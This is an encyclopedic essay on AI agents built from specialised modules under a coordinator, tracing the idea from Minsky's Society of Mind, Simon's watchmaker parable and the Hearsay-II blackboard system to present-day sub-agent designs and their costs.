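# Agents built from specialised modules under a central coordinator: Minsky's society of mind and its record in AI systems

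## What it means to build an agent from modules and a coordinator

A modular agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system in which specialised parts, called modules, work on a task while a coordinator divides the task among them and combines their results. Engineers were building similar machines by the 1970s, and in *The Society of Mind* (1986) the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described the human mind as a society of simple specialists. The alternative is a single system that does everything itself.

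Most modules today are language models. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions, write code or draft a plan. It reads and writes in tokens, units about as long as a short word or a piece of a longer one, and its developer usually charges by the token. The context window is the number of tokens the model can take into account at once.

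A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are programs it can call, such as a web browser, a calculator or a reservation service. An AI agent is a program, today usually a language model in a loop, that observes, decides and acts through such tools. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, the result goes into the model's context window, and the model chooses again until the task ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts memory as a tool and uses "scaffolding" to mean the tools and the code that connects them to the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes delegating tasks to other agents in its definition of what an AI agent can do.

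A coordinator is an agent that delegates parts of a task to other agents, called its sub-agents. Anthropic's guidance, *Building agents* (2026), defines sub-agents as agents that work under a coordinator and have their own context window, tools and instructions. Other writers call the coordinator an orchestrator, a lead agent or a manager. A single agent does the whole task in one continuous record of work, while two or more agents on one task make a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, distinguish the two by the number of places where reasoning happens. An agent that rereads and criticises its own draft still counts as single, because one model controls one sequential loop.

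### One trip, planned twice

Suppose two people in Madrid want to spend Thursday to Sunday in Lisbon and Porto for at most €900. The agent that plans their trip has a route module with timetables, a budget module with a spreadsheet, a booking module with access to hotels and carriers, and a coordinator. Only the coordinator receives the full request.

The coordinator first divides the task. It assigns the order of cities and the connections between them to the route module, the split of the €900 to the budget module, and the search for available rooms to the booking module. Each module returns a proposal. The route module puts Lisbon first and Porto second, with fares totalling €340. The budget module allocates €250 to transport, €390 to lodging and €260 to food and everything else. The booking module finds three nights for €370.

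The fares exceed the transport allowance by €90. The route module has no spending limit and the budget module has no timetable, so neither can repair the plan alone. The coordinator has both proposals. It adds the €20 left over from the rooms to the transport allowance and sends the route module back to look for fares of at most €270. The new route costs €265, but it visits Porto first, so the hotel dates are wrong. The route module cannot contact the booking module directly, so the coordinator must pass on the change. Rooms for the new dates again cost €370. The coordinator tells the booking module to pay only after confirming that the total is €895, every night has a room in the right city, and each connection leaves after the previous one arrives.

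Real systems follow much the same cycle. The orchestrator in *InconLens* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in agent teams, breaks up the request, assigns the subtasks and monitors progress, then continues, changes strategy or stops. All communication passes through the orchestrator, and the other agents generally cannot see the full task. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) therefore treats the coordinator's limits as limits on the whole system. If the coordinator divides the task badly, every module downstream works on the wrong thing.

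Passing on the hotel dates is another point where the system can fail. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a similar case in software review, where one sub-agent finds a security flaw relevant to another's analysis of the architecture. The second sub-agent receives the finding only if the coordinator recognises the connection, and details are often lost after several such handoffs.

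A single agent with the same timetables, spreadsheet and reservation service would book the trip without sending messages to other modules, so no handoff could lose the dates. It would search for connections and find the €340 fares with the €900 limit still in its context window. It would then look up rooms, work out what remains for transport, search again, change the hotel dates, add up the total and pay.

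The single agent has problems too. It runs its searches one after another, and it alone checks the plan it made. Every timetable it opened also stays in its record. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* says that in long programming sessions, old files and abandoned lines of inquiry slow responses and raise token costs. *Large Language Model Agent*, a survey by Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), points out that when the record threatens to outgrow the context window, the system has to summarise it or keep only a selection. So a single agent can lose information when its record gets too long, just as a team loses it in messages between agents.

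### Four ways to specialise a module

A "route module" could be specialised in different ways. It could have different trained weights from the other modules. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts and that determine what the network does. A company could train one network on timetables and another on prices. It could also choose models of different sizes. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, explains how to run Explore, a sub-agent that searches through code, on a cheaper model.

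Specialising a model by instructions requires no training. One copy of the model can be told to plan routes and another to keep spending within budget. Orchestrators and sub-agents often share one model and differ only in their instructions or a little extra training, according to *Modeling User-System Behavior for Training-free Building of Private Domain Conversational Agents* (2025).

Modules can also differ in their tools. In the trip example, only the booking module can spend money. Similarly, Explore can read files but cannot change them. These restrictions hold whatever text the model produces, so they help with security as well as focus.

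Finally, two modules with the same weights, instructions and tools can still differ in the information in their context windows. One might have only Portuguese railway timetables and the other only airline schedules. Anthropic's programming guide *Subagents in the SDK* lists context isolation first among the uses of sub-agents, ahead of parallel work and specialised instructions.

These differences affect what it would mean for a modular system to outperform a single agent. A single agent can load the route planner's instructions when it needs to plan the route, and it can hold every tool on the list, but it cannot run on two sets of weights at once or easily keep one part of its record from influencing another. If a team of identical models with different instructions outperforms the single agent, its modules had no expertise that the single agent lacked, and the advantage probably came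 from separated information, parallel work or more computation.

### Votes, discussions and pipelines

Several agents can work on a task without a coordinator. In a vote, each agent attempts the whole task and the majority answer wins. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025) describes a more elaborate version in which every agent may either propose a new answer or vote for an existing one, and a new proposal interrupts the voting so that all the agents can reconsider. The agent whose answer wins then writes the final answer with the other proposals in view. For the trip, the agents would produce several complete itineraries and choose among them. Voting can override one agent's mistake, but it doesn't divide the task into smaller parts.

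Agents can also divide the labour without a central authority, by discussing freely as equals. Each agent reads what its neighbours write, and the failure of one need not stop the rest, an advantage that *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) stresses. But if *n* agents all exchange messages with one another, they need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections, whereas a coordinator with *n* modules needs *n*. With three the count is the same, but with ten it is 45 against 10. Experience with current models also favours some hierarchy. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently as long as they can treat one another like tools, with a defined request and a defined result, but have trouble working as long-lived peers with no clear order among them.

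In a fixed pipeline, a programmer sets the order of the modules in advance. The route module passes its plan to the budget module, which passes it to the booking module. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* (December 2024) calls this a workflow, because code written beforehand determines the path. A coordinator decides on the subtasks after it has read the request. If the budget module in a pipeline found the fares for the Lisbon trip €90 too high, the pipeline could not return to the timetables unless the programmer had foreseen that conflict and built a return path. The medical taxonomy *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) uses this difference as its test of central orchestration, looking for an explicitly defined orchestrator and for control that visibly runs in both directions.

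Many working systems combine a central coordinator with direct sharing between modules. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The lead was told to divide the problem and assign the parts, which makes it a coordinator. But the helpers also claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database, where any of them could find another's results without going through the lead.

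### What counts as winning

Researchers usually judge agents by their accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, an agent tries to resolve problems that people reported in real software projects. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices for this kind of testing are only beginning to emerge. The US standards agency used the document to seek comments on draft guidance until March 2026.

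Money is a separate measure. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to a launch report on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *最强Fable 5.2震撼发布！费马大定理30小时形式化，全面碾压Opus 5.5* (2026). Suppose that the single agent reads 100,000 tokens and writes 5,000 while it plans the trip, which costs $1.00. If the coordinator and its modules together read 198,000 and write 12,000, they use twice as many tokens and cost about $2.06. The bill slightly more than doubles because a model has to write each message, and written tokens cost five times as much as read ones. Coordination overhead is the extra computation that goes into dividing work, exchanging messages and combining results. Kim and colleagues express it as a percentage of what the single agent uses, which here gives 100%.

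Running modules in parallel can still save time. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an engineer's account of working with sub-agents, three tasks run in parallel took about twelve minutes, when running them one after another would have taken about twenty-five. Parallel work saves no time, however, if the modules must wait for one another. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), an article in the German trade press, reports that one company measured roughly twice the speed after it replaced a team of agents with a single agent.

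A claim that one design beats another must therefore name the measure and rest on a fair comparison. Both sides need the same model and tools, since a team with a stronger model may win because of the model. They also need equal computation, because a single agent or a team with twice the tokens can search longer or check its work again, and may win for that reason alone. Kim and colleagues complain that earlier comparisons mixed different prompts, tools and budgets. In their own experiments, they gave every design the same prompts and tools and matched the maximum total number of reasoning rounds, so a single agent had proportionally more rounds than each member of a team. Equal rounds can still use unequal numbers of tokens, so other experimenters match the thinking budget, the number of tokens a system may use for reasoning before it answers.

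The two runs on the Fermat proof differed in many ways at once. Martin's thousand agents finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as an earlier team that took 11 days, and wrote a third as many tokens. But Martin's team also had a newer model, many more members and 47 lemmas that the earlier project had already proved, while the earlier team had a specialised platform and a researcher to direct it. Both runs used teams, so the comparison doesn't show how a single agent would have done.

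Even a fair result applies only to the model that produced it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) observes that the code around a model encodes assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. A coordinator that made up for one model's weakness may only add overhead to a later model.

The central question is when, why and by how much a team under a coordinator outperforms a single agent, and what it costs. In a June 2025 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic reported that a lead agent with sub-agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that in several companies' systems, a single agent that loads specialised instructions as needed frequently did better work than a design with sub-agents, often faster and for less money.

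## Minsky's theory of the mind as a society of agents, 1970s to 1986

In the late 1960s Minsky, the mathematician Seymour Papert and their students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a robot that looked at a structure of children's blocks and copied it. The robot had a television camera, a computer and a mechanical hand with touch sensors in its fingertips. In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) recalled that the vision programs often went wrong, so the group wrote more programs that checked a block's position by touch. Other programs kept the hand clear of obstacles, planned the building and verified that each planned step had happened. The work took several years and hundreds of small programs.

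No single method worked well. The robot could rarely make out a shape by sight alone, and also needed to know which objects were likely to be there. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003), a sympathetic account by a younger colleague of Minsky's at MIT, traces the theory to this experience.

The trouble with stacking blocks was surprising because programs had already done things people find much harder. One had solved problems in mathematical logic in 1956, and another did college calculus in 1961. Minsky's explanation was that neither program contained more than about a hundred facts, most of them alike, whereas stacking blocks takes knowledge of shape, colour, space, time, support and balance. Each kind needs its own representation and skills. On this view, a mind needs elaborate management more because its knowledge is varied than because there is so much of it.

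Artificial intelligence researchers usually pictured a problem solver as one agent rather than a society of agents. In 1962 Allen Newell, one of the field's founders, wrote that it should be "a single personality, wandering over a goal net" like an explorer crossing open country, and that it should carry one context with it everywhere. His description closely resembles today's single agent. According to Singh, Minsky and Papert had found that the tasks and subtasks of even ordinary activities overwhelmed such a problem solver.

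The theory developed slowly from a hypothesis that Minsky (1988) dated to the early 1970s in *ONR Final Report 1988*, a report to the US Navy's research office. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) argued that the parts used in theories of common sense had been too small and unstructured, and proposed larger packets of linked facts and procedures, called frames. By 1976 Minsky and Papert had a substantial draft of a joint book, but they abandoned it because the ideas were not mature enough. Papert turned to theories of education, and Minsky finished the book alone.

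### Inside Builder

The book's main example is Builder, the part of a child's mind that makes towers. Builder switches on three other processes. Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts one more block on it, and End checks whether it is high enough. Add in turn switches on Find to locate a block, Get to pick it up, and Put to place it on top. Below these, See recognises blocks, Move guides the arm, and Grasp and Release work the fingers. The breakdown continues down to processes that move individual muscles.

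Each of these processes is a Minsky agent, a process too simple to be intelligent alone. Minsky wrote just "agent", but that word now usually means a whole AI program. An agency is a group of Minsky agents that together do what none can do alone. Whenever a part of the theory had to do something complicated, Minsky replaced it with a group of simpler parts. Otherwise, he warned, the theory would resemble the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a person hidden inside.

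In Minsky's theory, Builder is both an agent and an agency. From outside, it seems to know how to build towers, but inside there are only switches that turn one another on and off. The skill lies in how the switches are connected. The same switches connected differently would do something else, so a list of them would not be enough to predict what Builder does.

In Minsky's theory, two agents may each need the other's help, so the connections between agents do not always form a tree with one boss at each branch. When one block hides another, See needs Move to push the front block aside, and Move needs See to check that the arm's path is clear, so neither can be permanently in charge. Each must also remember its unfinished job while it does the other's. With enough temporary memory, the same agents can work on several jobs at once, so a mind does not need a new set of parts for every task.

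To explain longer-lasting memory, Minsky introduced the K-line, short for knowledge-line. When a child solves a problem, a K-line forms and connects to the agents that were active at the time. Activating the K-line later switches those agents on again. In *K-Lines*, Minsky (1979) called the result a partial mental state because it restores only some of what the mind was doing. Kenneth Haase, a student at MIT, compared this to smearing red paint on your hands before you repair a bicycle. Every tool you use gets red marks, and next time you take out the red tools.

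Agents reactivated by a memory may conflict with those already active. If the remembered agents always took priority, a memory could erase the work in progress. The memory might contribute little if the current agents always did. Minsky also considered suppressing both groups. He thought it would be best to activate only the memories that help with the present problem, but that no simple strategy could be expected to do this.

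Minsky used a difference-engine to give Builder a goal, which switches and memories could not do. A difference-engine is an agency that contains a description of a desired situation. Differences between the description and the actual situation switch on parts that tend to reduce those differences. If the description is a tower of three blocks and only two are standing, the missing block activates Add. If somebody knocks the tower down, the differences return and building resumes, so Builder looks determined to an observer.

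Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had invented the method in the late 1950s for a program called the General Problem Solver. Singh suggests that the mind in Minsky's theory is full of such machines at every level. Newell's explorer thus became one component of a mind, which could contain many explorers with different goals.

Minsky suspected that much of what a person knows is what not to do. In the early block-building work, one danger was that Find would choose a block that was holding up the tower and Grasp would seize it. A suppressor interrupts such a mistake after the bad state of mind has occurred, while a censor acts earlier, on the mental activity that leads to the mistake. According to the book's *Glossary and Bibliography*, suppressors are easier to construct and need less memory, but are much less efficient.

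Some mistakes can occur in any task, not only in building with blocks. Minsky divided the brain into an A-brain, which senses and acts on the outside world, and a B-brain, which is connected only to the A-brain and can catch such mistakes. The B-brain can detect that the A-brain is repeating itself or getting lost in detail, and then interrupt it or shift it to another level of detail. It can do this without knowing what the A-brain is working on, just as a management consultant can help a company without mastering its trade.

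This ignorance can also lead the B-brain to interfere with useful work. If the A-brain is adding a long column of numbers, the B-brain may mistake the necessary repetition for a loop. A C-brain could supervise the B-brain, and so on, but Minsky warned that two brains that monitored each other too closely might become unstable.

### Signals without a shared language

Minsky argued that translation becomes harder as the two languages become smaller. An English word has many meanings, and a translator can usually find one that a French word shares. Two agents that each do only one or two things may have nothing in common, in which case no translation is possible. The agent Get, for example, only turns other processes on, so it has almost no vocabulary for sending a message to the agent See.

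In the mid-1970s Carl Hewitt proposed Actors, a model of computing in which many programs run at once and solve problems by exchanging messages. Minsky's theory differed from this work because he and Papert thought that most of its agents were too simple to understand one another's messages, so the theory needed other ways to connect them.

The simplest way for one agent to communicate with others is to switch them on. Seeing an apple activates a K-line, a connection formed during earlier successes, which puts the agencies for colour, shape and taste into the states they would have for an apple. The sender does not need to know how the taste agency represents sweetness, because the K-line already makes the connection.

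In Minsky's theory, agents without a direct connection can communicate through a shared bundle of wires. Each sender connects to a random subset of the wires, and receivers gradually learn which patterns matter to them. The computer scientist Calvin Mooers had invented this random coding. Even a small bundle is useful because 100 wires contain about 17 trillion different sets of ten, so two senders will rarely connect to the same set.

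The parts often coordinate without sending messages. For example, one agency might represent a cup's position relative to the body and another its position in the room. A paranome links the two representations, so a change in one immediately produces the matching change in the other.

In Minsky's scheme, only large agencies need something like a language. The sender rebuilds its idea step by step and sends a signal at each step, and the receiver performs a corresponding step with its own representations. This works only as far as the two agree on what the signals mean. Minsky accepted that misunderstandings would be common, because thoughts themselves are ambiguous.

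Because agencies rarely understand one another, one usually uses another without knowing how it works, which Minsky called exploitation. He described growing sleepy over a problem and then imagining that a rival was about to solve it, which made him angry enough to keep working. In the theory's terms, the agency Work used a fantasy to arouse Anger, which held off Sleep. Minsky thought that limits on what one agency can do to another protect the whole. If Work could turn off Sleep directly, people would quickly wear out their bodies, so he supposed that evolution had removed such direct connections.

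### Whether the theory has a coordinator

The theory contains many managers, but none of them runs the whole mind. Minsky rejected the idea that a person's decisions come from a single center of control, which he called the single-agent fallacy. If a Self inside the head watched what the senses deliver and decided what to do, we would still need to explain how it watches and decides. Putting a smaller Self inside it only postpones the question, and a Self with no parts explains nothing.

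Minsky thought people believe in a central Self partly because the belief is useful. It is useful because a person has one body, has to remember who was told what, and finds it hard to think two similar thoughts at once. Stable ideals also keep people from abandoning every long-range plan. His account of the mind therefore includes agencies that change slowly and hold other agencies to a plan, but they are among the mind's parts, not above them.

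Other managers appear as a child grows up. When an adult pours water from a short, wide jar into a tall, thin one, young children typically say that there is now more water. *Papert's Principle* (1988), a section of the book printed separately, explains how an older child gets the right answer with three low-level Minsky agents. Tall responds to the greater height and would give the answer "more". Thin responds to the smaller width and would give the answer "less". Confined responds to the water having stayed in the jars, which means that its amount didn't change.

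The older child also has two administrators, Appearance and History. Appearance takes its answer from Tall or Thin. When both are active, it gives no answer, and the answer comes from History, which uses Confined. Papert had proposed this explanation in the 1960s, and Minsky generalised it as Papert's Principle, which holds that some of the most important steps in mental growth come from "acquiring new administrative ways to use what one already knows."

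An administrator helps only if it groups the right agents together. Tall and Thin belong together because both rely on appearance, so when they disagree, appearance is an unreliable guide. Minsky argued that the child would do worse if one administrator managed Tall and Confined instead.

Minsky's rule for conflicts between agents is the Principle of Non-Compromise. Suppose Builder is still adding blocks when Wrecker, which makes a child knock towers down, becomes active. The longer they conflict, the weaker their shared manager, Play-with-Blocks, becomes against its rivals, Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. If the conflict continues, it also weakens Play, the manager one level up, until Eat or Sleep takes control. No agent has to judge whether the tower is high enough, and the losing agencies may stay active and regain control later. Minsky wrote that a mind does "not necessarily" need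 a topmost center of control.

Minsky admitted that good human supervisors would try to settle such a quarrel first, but he wrote that tiny agents do not know enough to negotiate. Larger agencies might be able to, and in a real child Wrecker might hold off for one more block in exchange for a louder crash. Singh gives managers a more active role in non-compromise. When two parts disagree, a manager can treat the disagreement as a sign that the problem needs a new description, and bring in a third part with a different point of view.

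The book is less definite about how managers learn. Minsky described an early learning machine, the Snarc, that strengthened connections after each success. It learned easy mazes, but on a complicated maze the same part might suggest a good move at one moment and a bad one at another, and a later reward strengthened both.

Minsky used the example of a shop to compare local and global rewards. The owner tells the manager to increase sales, the manager tells a salesman to sell radios, and the salesman wins a large order that the shop cannot fill. A local scheme rewards the salesman for doing what the manager asked, while a global scheme gives no reward because the order did not help the owner. Local rewards are easier to arrange and let many parts learn at once. Learning from global rewards is slower, but it could eventually teach the salesman to check the stock. Minsky thought a mind probably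 used both.

### What today's coordinators share with the theory

The coordinator of the trip to Lisbon and Porto does several things that Minsky described. It splits a goal into subgoals, which he called the most powerful known way to solve a hard problem. Like every supervisor in the book, it sees only a fraction of the work below it, and it uses the route module's result without following the search that produced it. Engineers can also add something like a B-brain, a separate program that checks whether an agent is stuck in a loop. A permission check that blocks a payment works much like a suppressor.

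A language model that can plan a route is already intelligent, so by Minsky's standard a theory of intelligence would have to break it down further. The glossary of *The Society of Mind* uses "society" for the parts of a mind and "community" for organisations of people, because Minsky did not want to suggest that the two were alike. A team of language models is closer to a community, but researchers kept Minsky's phrase in 2023 when they described such groups as "natural language-based societies of mind".

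Builder is also much less capable than a modern coordinator. It doesn't choose which parts get which jobs, since the connections already determine that. It doesn't plan, and it has no way to handle accidents. It is more like a fixed pipeline with a loop. A coordinator that invents and revises subtasks does what Minsky assigned to large agencies, or to many managers together.

Communication is also different. The route and budget modules both use ordinary language, so they largely avoid the problem of tiny languages. Minsky's argument implies that they should, because two large vocabularies overlap. A message may still leave out something the receiver needs.

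The two designs also handle conflict differently. The Lisbon coordinator settled the conflict over fares with a compromise and stayed in charge. Under Minsky's principle, a long dispute between the modules would have weakened the coordinator until a rival took over, but a typical coordinator design has no rival.

Minsky objected to a single ruler as an explanation of intelligence, so his objection does not show that systems with a central coordinator are badly designed. Putting a capable model in charge does not explain the model's intelligence, but the system may still plan a trip well.

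Minsky's case for dividing a mind into parts depends on those parts working in different ways. The robot gained from touch because touch supplied information that the camera could not. The same argument supports a team whose modules have different training, tools or information. It gives much less reason to expect that several copies of one model with different instructions will outperform a single copy. Minsky also did not specify how much computation the division is worth, because he was trying to explain minds rather than compare two machines using the same amount of computation.

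### Criticism and replies

The book was popular from the start. A review in Publishers Weekly (1987) praised its wit and called its new terminology a major contribution. But Singh writes that few researchers had tried to implement much of the theory by 2003, partly because Minsky presented it in fragments and scattered the mechanical details through the text.

Minsky conceded much of this. He wrote in the book's glossary that nobody had yet simulated its theories, partly because they were "not specified clearly enough" and partly because older computers were too small and slow. A programmer implementing K-lines, for example, has to decide how to find the right K-line for a new problem, how to adapt the old solution, and how to record failures. The book gives several possible policies for some of these decisions but no complete procedure.

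The lack of a working model also makes the theory hard to test. Minsky drew his evidence largely from everyday experience, child psychology and the robot. The robot is good evidence that combining sight, touch and prior knowledge can help, but his account includes no success rates and no comparison with an undivided program. Papert was more specific in explaining the water jars, because he identified which grouping should work and which should fail. Showing that children's minds contain anything like Appearance and History would still require an experiment.

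Minsky had already answered the demand for detail in 1977, arguing that many questions about the mind concern its overall organisation, and that low-level detail would miss the point if machines built from it could not think. This is a reasonable defence of a research programme but a less persuasive defence of the theory, because without the details no program's failure can be evidence against it.

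In 1991 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published four reviews of the book, including Matthew Ginsberg's and George Reeke's, each titled *The society of mind*. Another reviewer, Dyer, offered alternative ways to represent frames in networks of simple connected elements. Minsky's *Society of Mind* (1991), a 26-page response to the reviewers, filled one gap with a step-by-step scheme for communication between large agencies. It also explained that he had reused the words "agent" and "agency" because English had no standard way to distinguish a process seen from outside from the machinery inside it.

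Singh attributes the lack of implementations to Minsky being ahead of his time. In the 1980s and 1990s few researchers could work across learning, language, perception and action, and the field split into dozens of specialities. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole reason, because Newell's later theory of the mind, Soar, was also very broad, and researchers built a series of versions of it. Soar starts from a small set of basic mechanisms, which gives a programmer somewhere to begin, whereas Minsky insisted that no small set would be enough.

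The two theories also had similarities. In a 1993 review, Minsky compared K-lines to the way Soar stores the result of a solved problem for reuse. He also likened the way managers in his theory bring in new agents after a conflict to the way Soar opens a new line of search when it gets stuck.

### Attempts to build it

Programmers have mostly borrowed one idea at a time from Minsky's theory. In the 1980s Jaime Carbonell used the K-line theory to develop derivational analogy, in which a program stores the whole search that led to a solution, including the failed branches, and reapplies it to a similar problem. *The Society of Mind* directly inspired Pattie Maes's planning system, which was made of many simple connected parts. Erik Mueller's ThoughtTreasure combined facts and procedures to understand children's stories.

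Robert Hearn followed the book's mechanisms more closely, using several of Minsky's types of K-lines and frames to control a simulated robot. He then worked on a programming language with K-lines as a basic element. Rodney Brooks had already written a language for programming real robots as networks of simple elements. According to Singh, the main difficulty in this kind of work was finding a convenient way to describe a complex agency so that a computer could translate the description into such small parts.

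Larger systems were hard to manage. In a blackboard system such as Hearsay-II, specialised programs read and write partial results in a shared memory. Singh points out that nobody had built one with even hundreds of specialists, because most would not understand one another's representations and those that did would often conflict. By 2003 the Cyc project had collected more than a million facts and rules about everyday life and divided them into regions, each with its own assumptions. But most of this knowledge was about the outside world, where an A-brain operates, and little was about how to think.

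Minsky returned to the question of management in *The Emotion Machine* (2006). The book describes critics, which are processes that recognise a kind of problem, and selectors, which switch on a way of thinking suited to it. For example, if a problem looks too complicated, a critic may activate a selector that makes the mind divide it into parts. If the problem looks familiar, another selector may start a search for an analogy. Singh, who described the book before its publication, wrote that selectors developed out of K-lines. Each selector activates a set of goals, knowledge and strategies, and Minsky also treated emotional states as sets of this kind.

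The book also expanded the A-brain and B-brain into six levels, from immediate reactions through deliberation and reflection to a person's ideals. Each level deals with problems in the levels beneath it. A selector changes how one mind works, unlike a coordinator, which divides a task among sub-agents. The selector's nearest modern equivalent may be a single agent that loads specialised instructions when it needs them.

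Singh implemented these ideas in EM-ONE, a program he wrote for his 2005 doctoral thesis at MIT. Two simulated robots tried to build simple structures together, such as a table, in a small world of sticks and blocks. EM-ONE's critics used a library of short stories about everyday physical, social and mental events to suggest what a robot should do next. When an action failed, higher-level critics looked for the fault in the thinking that had produced it. The program showed that critics could work together on a small scale, but Singh demonstrated it in one artificial world and did not compare it with an undivided system.

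## Early systems built from specialists, 1962 to 1991

Minsky argued for dividing a mind because it has to know many different kinds of things. Herbert Simon, who had helped invent the General Problem Solver, gave a different reason in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962): big jobs often fail partway, and dividing them limits how much work is lost.

Simon imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make equally good watches of about 1,000 parts each. Their telephones ring often, and when Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and makes a watch from ten of the larger ones. When Hora answers a call, he loses only the unfinished subassembly he was working on.

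Suppose that each time either watchmaker adds a part, there is a 1 in 100 chance that a call interrupts him. Tempus then finishes a watch with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, and loses about 100 parts of work with each failure. Hora must complete 111 assemblies (100 small, ten larger and the watch itself), but each attempt succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, about nine times in ten, and a failure loses only about five parts of work. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long. His estimate counts five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although most attempts succeed and use ten. If we count every part placed, Tempus places about 2.3 million per watch and Hora about 1,170, so the ratio is nearer 2,000.

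Hora's method also adds 110 steps for joining the subassemblies, so Tempus would be about a tenth faster if the telephone never rang. The two methods are equally fast when it rings about once for every 5,000 parts. Dividing a task into modules helps when failures are frequent and each one destroys a lot of work. An agent that seldom makes mistakes, or can save its progress, gains much less.

Simon's watchmaker story supports the case for modules more than the case for a coordinator, because nobody directs Hora's subassemblies. Simon used "hierarchy" for any system of parts within parts, and explicitly included systems in which no part has authority over another.

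The parts must still hold together on their own. Simon called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions within its parts are strong and the interactions between them are weak but not negligible. His example was a building with perfect insulation on the outside, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room reach a common temperature within hours, while the whole building takes days. In a table of heat flow rates between each pair of cubicles, the large numbers form blocks, one for each room, and every number outside the blocks is below some small value ε.

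Over a short time, each part therefore behaves almost independently of the others. Over a long time, the other parts matter only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict the building's behaviour. In the trip to Lisbon and Porto, the budget module needs only the total fare, a single summary figure like a room's thermometer reading. The link between the route and the hotels is much stronger, because reversing the order of the cities changes every booking.

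### Subgoals and the size of a search

Simon extended the argument to problem solving, using the example of a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar who can test only complete combinations needs about 50 billion billion tries on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the burglar can work on one dial at a time and needs about 500.

A planner can get a similar saving from subgoals. A plan of six steps with ten choices at each step has 10⁶, or a million, possible paths. If the planner knows the right situations to reach after steps two and four, it has three subgoals, including the final goal, spaced two steps apart. Each requires a search of 10² = 100 paths, so the total is 300. In general, a plan of *d* steps with *b* choices at each step has *b*ᵈ possible paths, and *k* evenly spaced subgoals, including the final goal, reduce the search to *k* × *b*ᵈᐟᵏ.

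Wrong subgoals quickly reduce the saving. Suppose the planner's subgoals are right nine times in ten, and it falls back on the full search after each failure. It then searches an average of up to 300 plus a tenth of a million, or 100,300 paths, nearly all of them because of the failures. That is still about ten times fewer than without subgoals, but perfect subgoals would have reduced the number more than 3,000 times. A mistake may also go undetected if a wrong subgoal leads to a poor plan instead of a dead end.

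Even correct subgoals can interact. The best way to reach the first may use up money or time that the third requires. If the planner has to check every combination, it again faces a million paths (100 × 100 × 100) instead of 300. One compromise is to keep the five best ways of reaching each subgoal. The planner then checks 100 + 500 + 500 = 1,100 paths and fails only if a way it needed was not among the five.

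As early reasoning programs grew, their builders had to keep pieces of knowledge from interfering with one another. Boer and Sileno explain in *Anchoring Distributed Agency* that the programs relied on formal logic to do this. When the pieces interacted in unforeseen ways, the program at best produced an obvious error and at worst kept running but behaved unintelligently. Interdependent steps still cause trouble for language models. In the 2025 tests by Kim and colleagues, every kind of team of agents did worse than a single agent on sequential planning.

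### Hearsay-II and the blackboard

The parts of understanding speech depend on one another. A listener who cannot distinguish "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings" could hear "till Bob rings" in four ways. Grammar may help to choose among them, but a grammar program needs some words to start from.

Between 1971 and 1976 the US defence research agency DARPA funded several groups to build programs that could understand connected speech. One of these programs, Hearsay-II at Carnegie Mellon University, had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and answered spoken questions about a collection of article abstracts. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues describe it in detail in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*.

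Its specialists were programs called knowledge sources. Each had a condition describing when it could contribute and an action to carry out when that condition was met. One turned segments of sound into possible syllables, another proposed words containing those syllables, and another checked whether a sequence of words fit the grammar. None of them contained information about which others existed.

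Knowledge sources communicate through a blackboard, a shared memory that holds hypotheses about the utterance. The blackboard has levels for segments, syllables, words, word sequences and phrases, among others. A hypothesis might be that the word "today" occurred between two particular moments. Each hypothesis has a credibility rating and links to the hypotheses that support it, and it competes with others at its level that cover the same stretch of time. Because a new hypothesis can trigger knowledge sources at any level, the system can propose words from sounds and also use partial phrases to suggest which words to look for in the sound.

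In a blackboard system, knowledge sources post their results to a shared blackboard, where other sources can use them. The source that posts a result doesn't have to specify which other sources need it, and no coordinator has to pass it on, whereas a coordinator did pass on the Lisbon hotel dates.

The difficulty was deciding which task to run next. In *Hearsay-II*, more than 200 tasks were often waiting at once (Erman and Lesser, 1978), and running them all would have filled the blackboard with competing guesses. A scheduler therefore estimated how useful each task would be and ran the one with the highest priority. The estimate depended on the hypotheses that triggered the task, a short description of what the task was likely to add, and the quality of the existing hypotheses for that part of the utterance. Each action changed the blackboard, so the scheduler then recalculated the priorities.

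The scheduler does only part of a coordinator's job. It chooses what runs next, but it does not divide the utterance into assignments. It also has no built-in information about any particular knowledge source, whereas each of Minsky's managers has its own parts to switch on.

### One question, step by step

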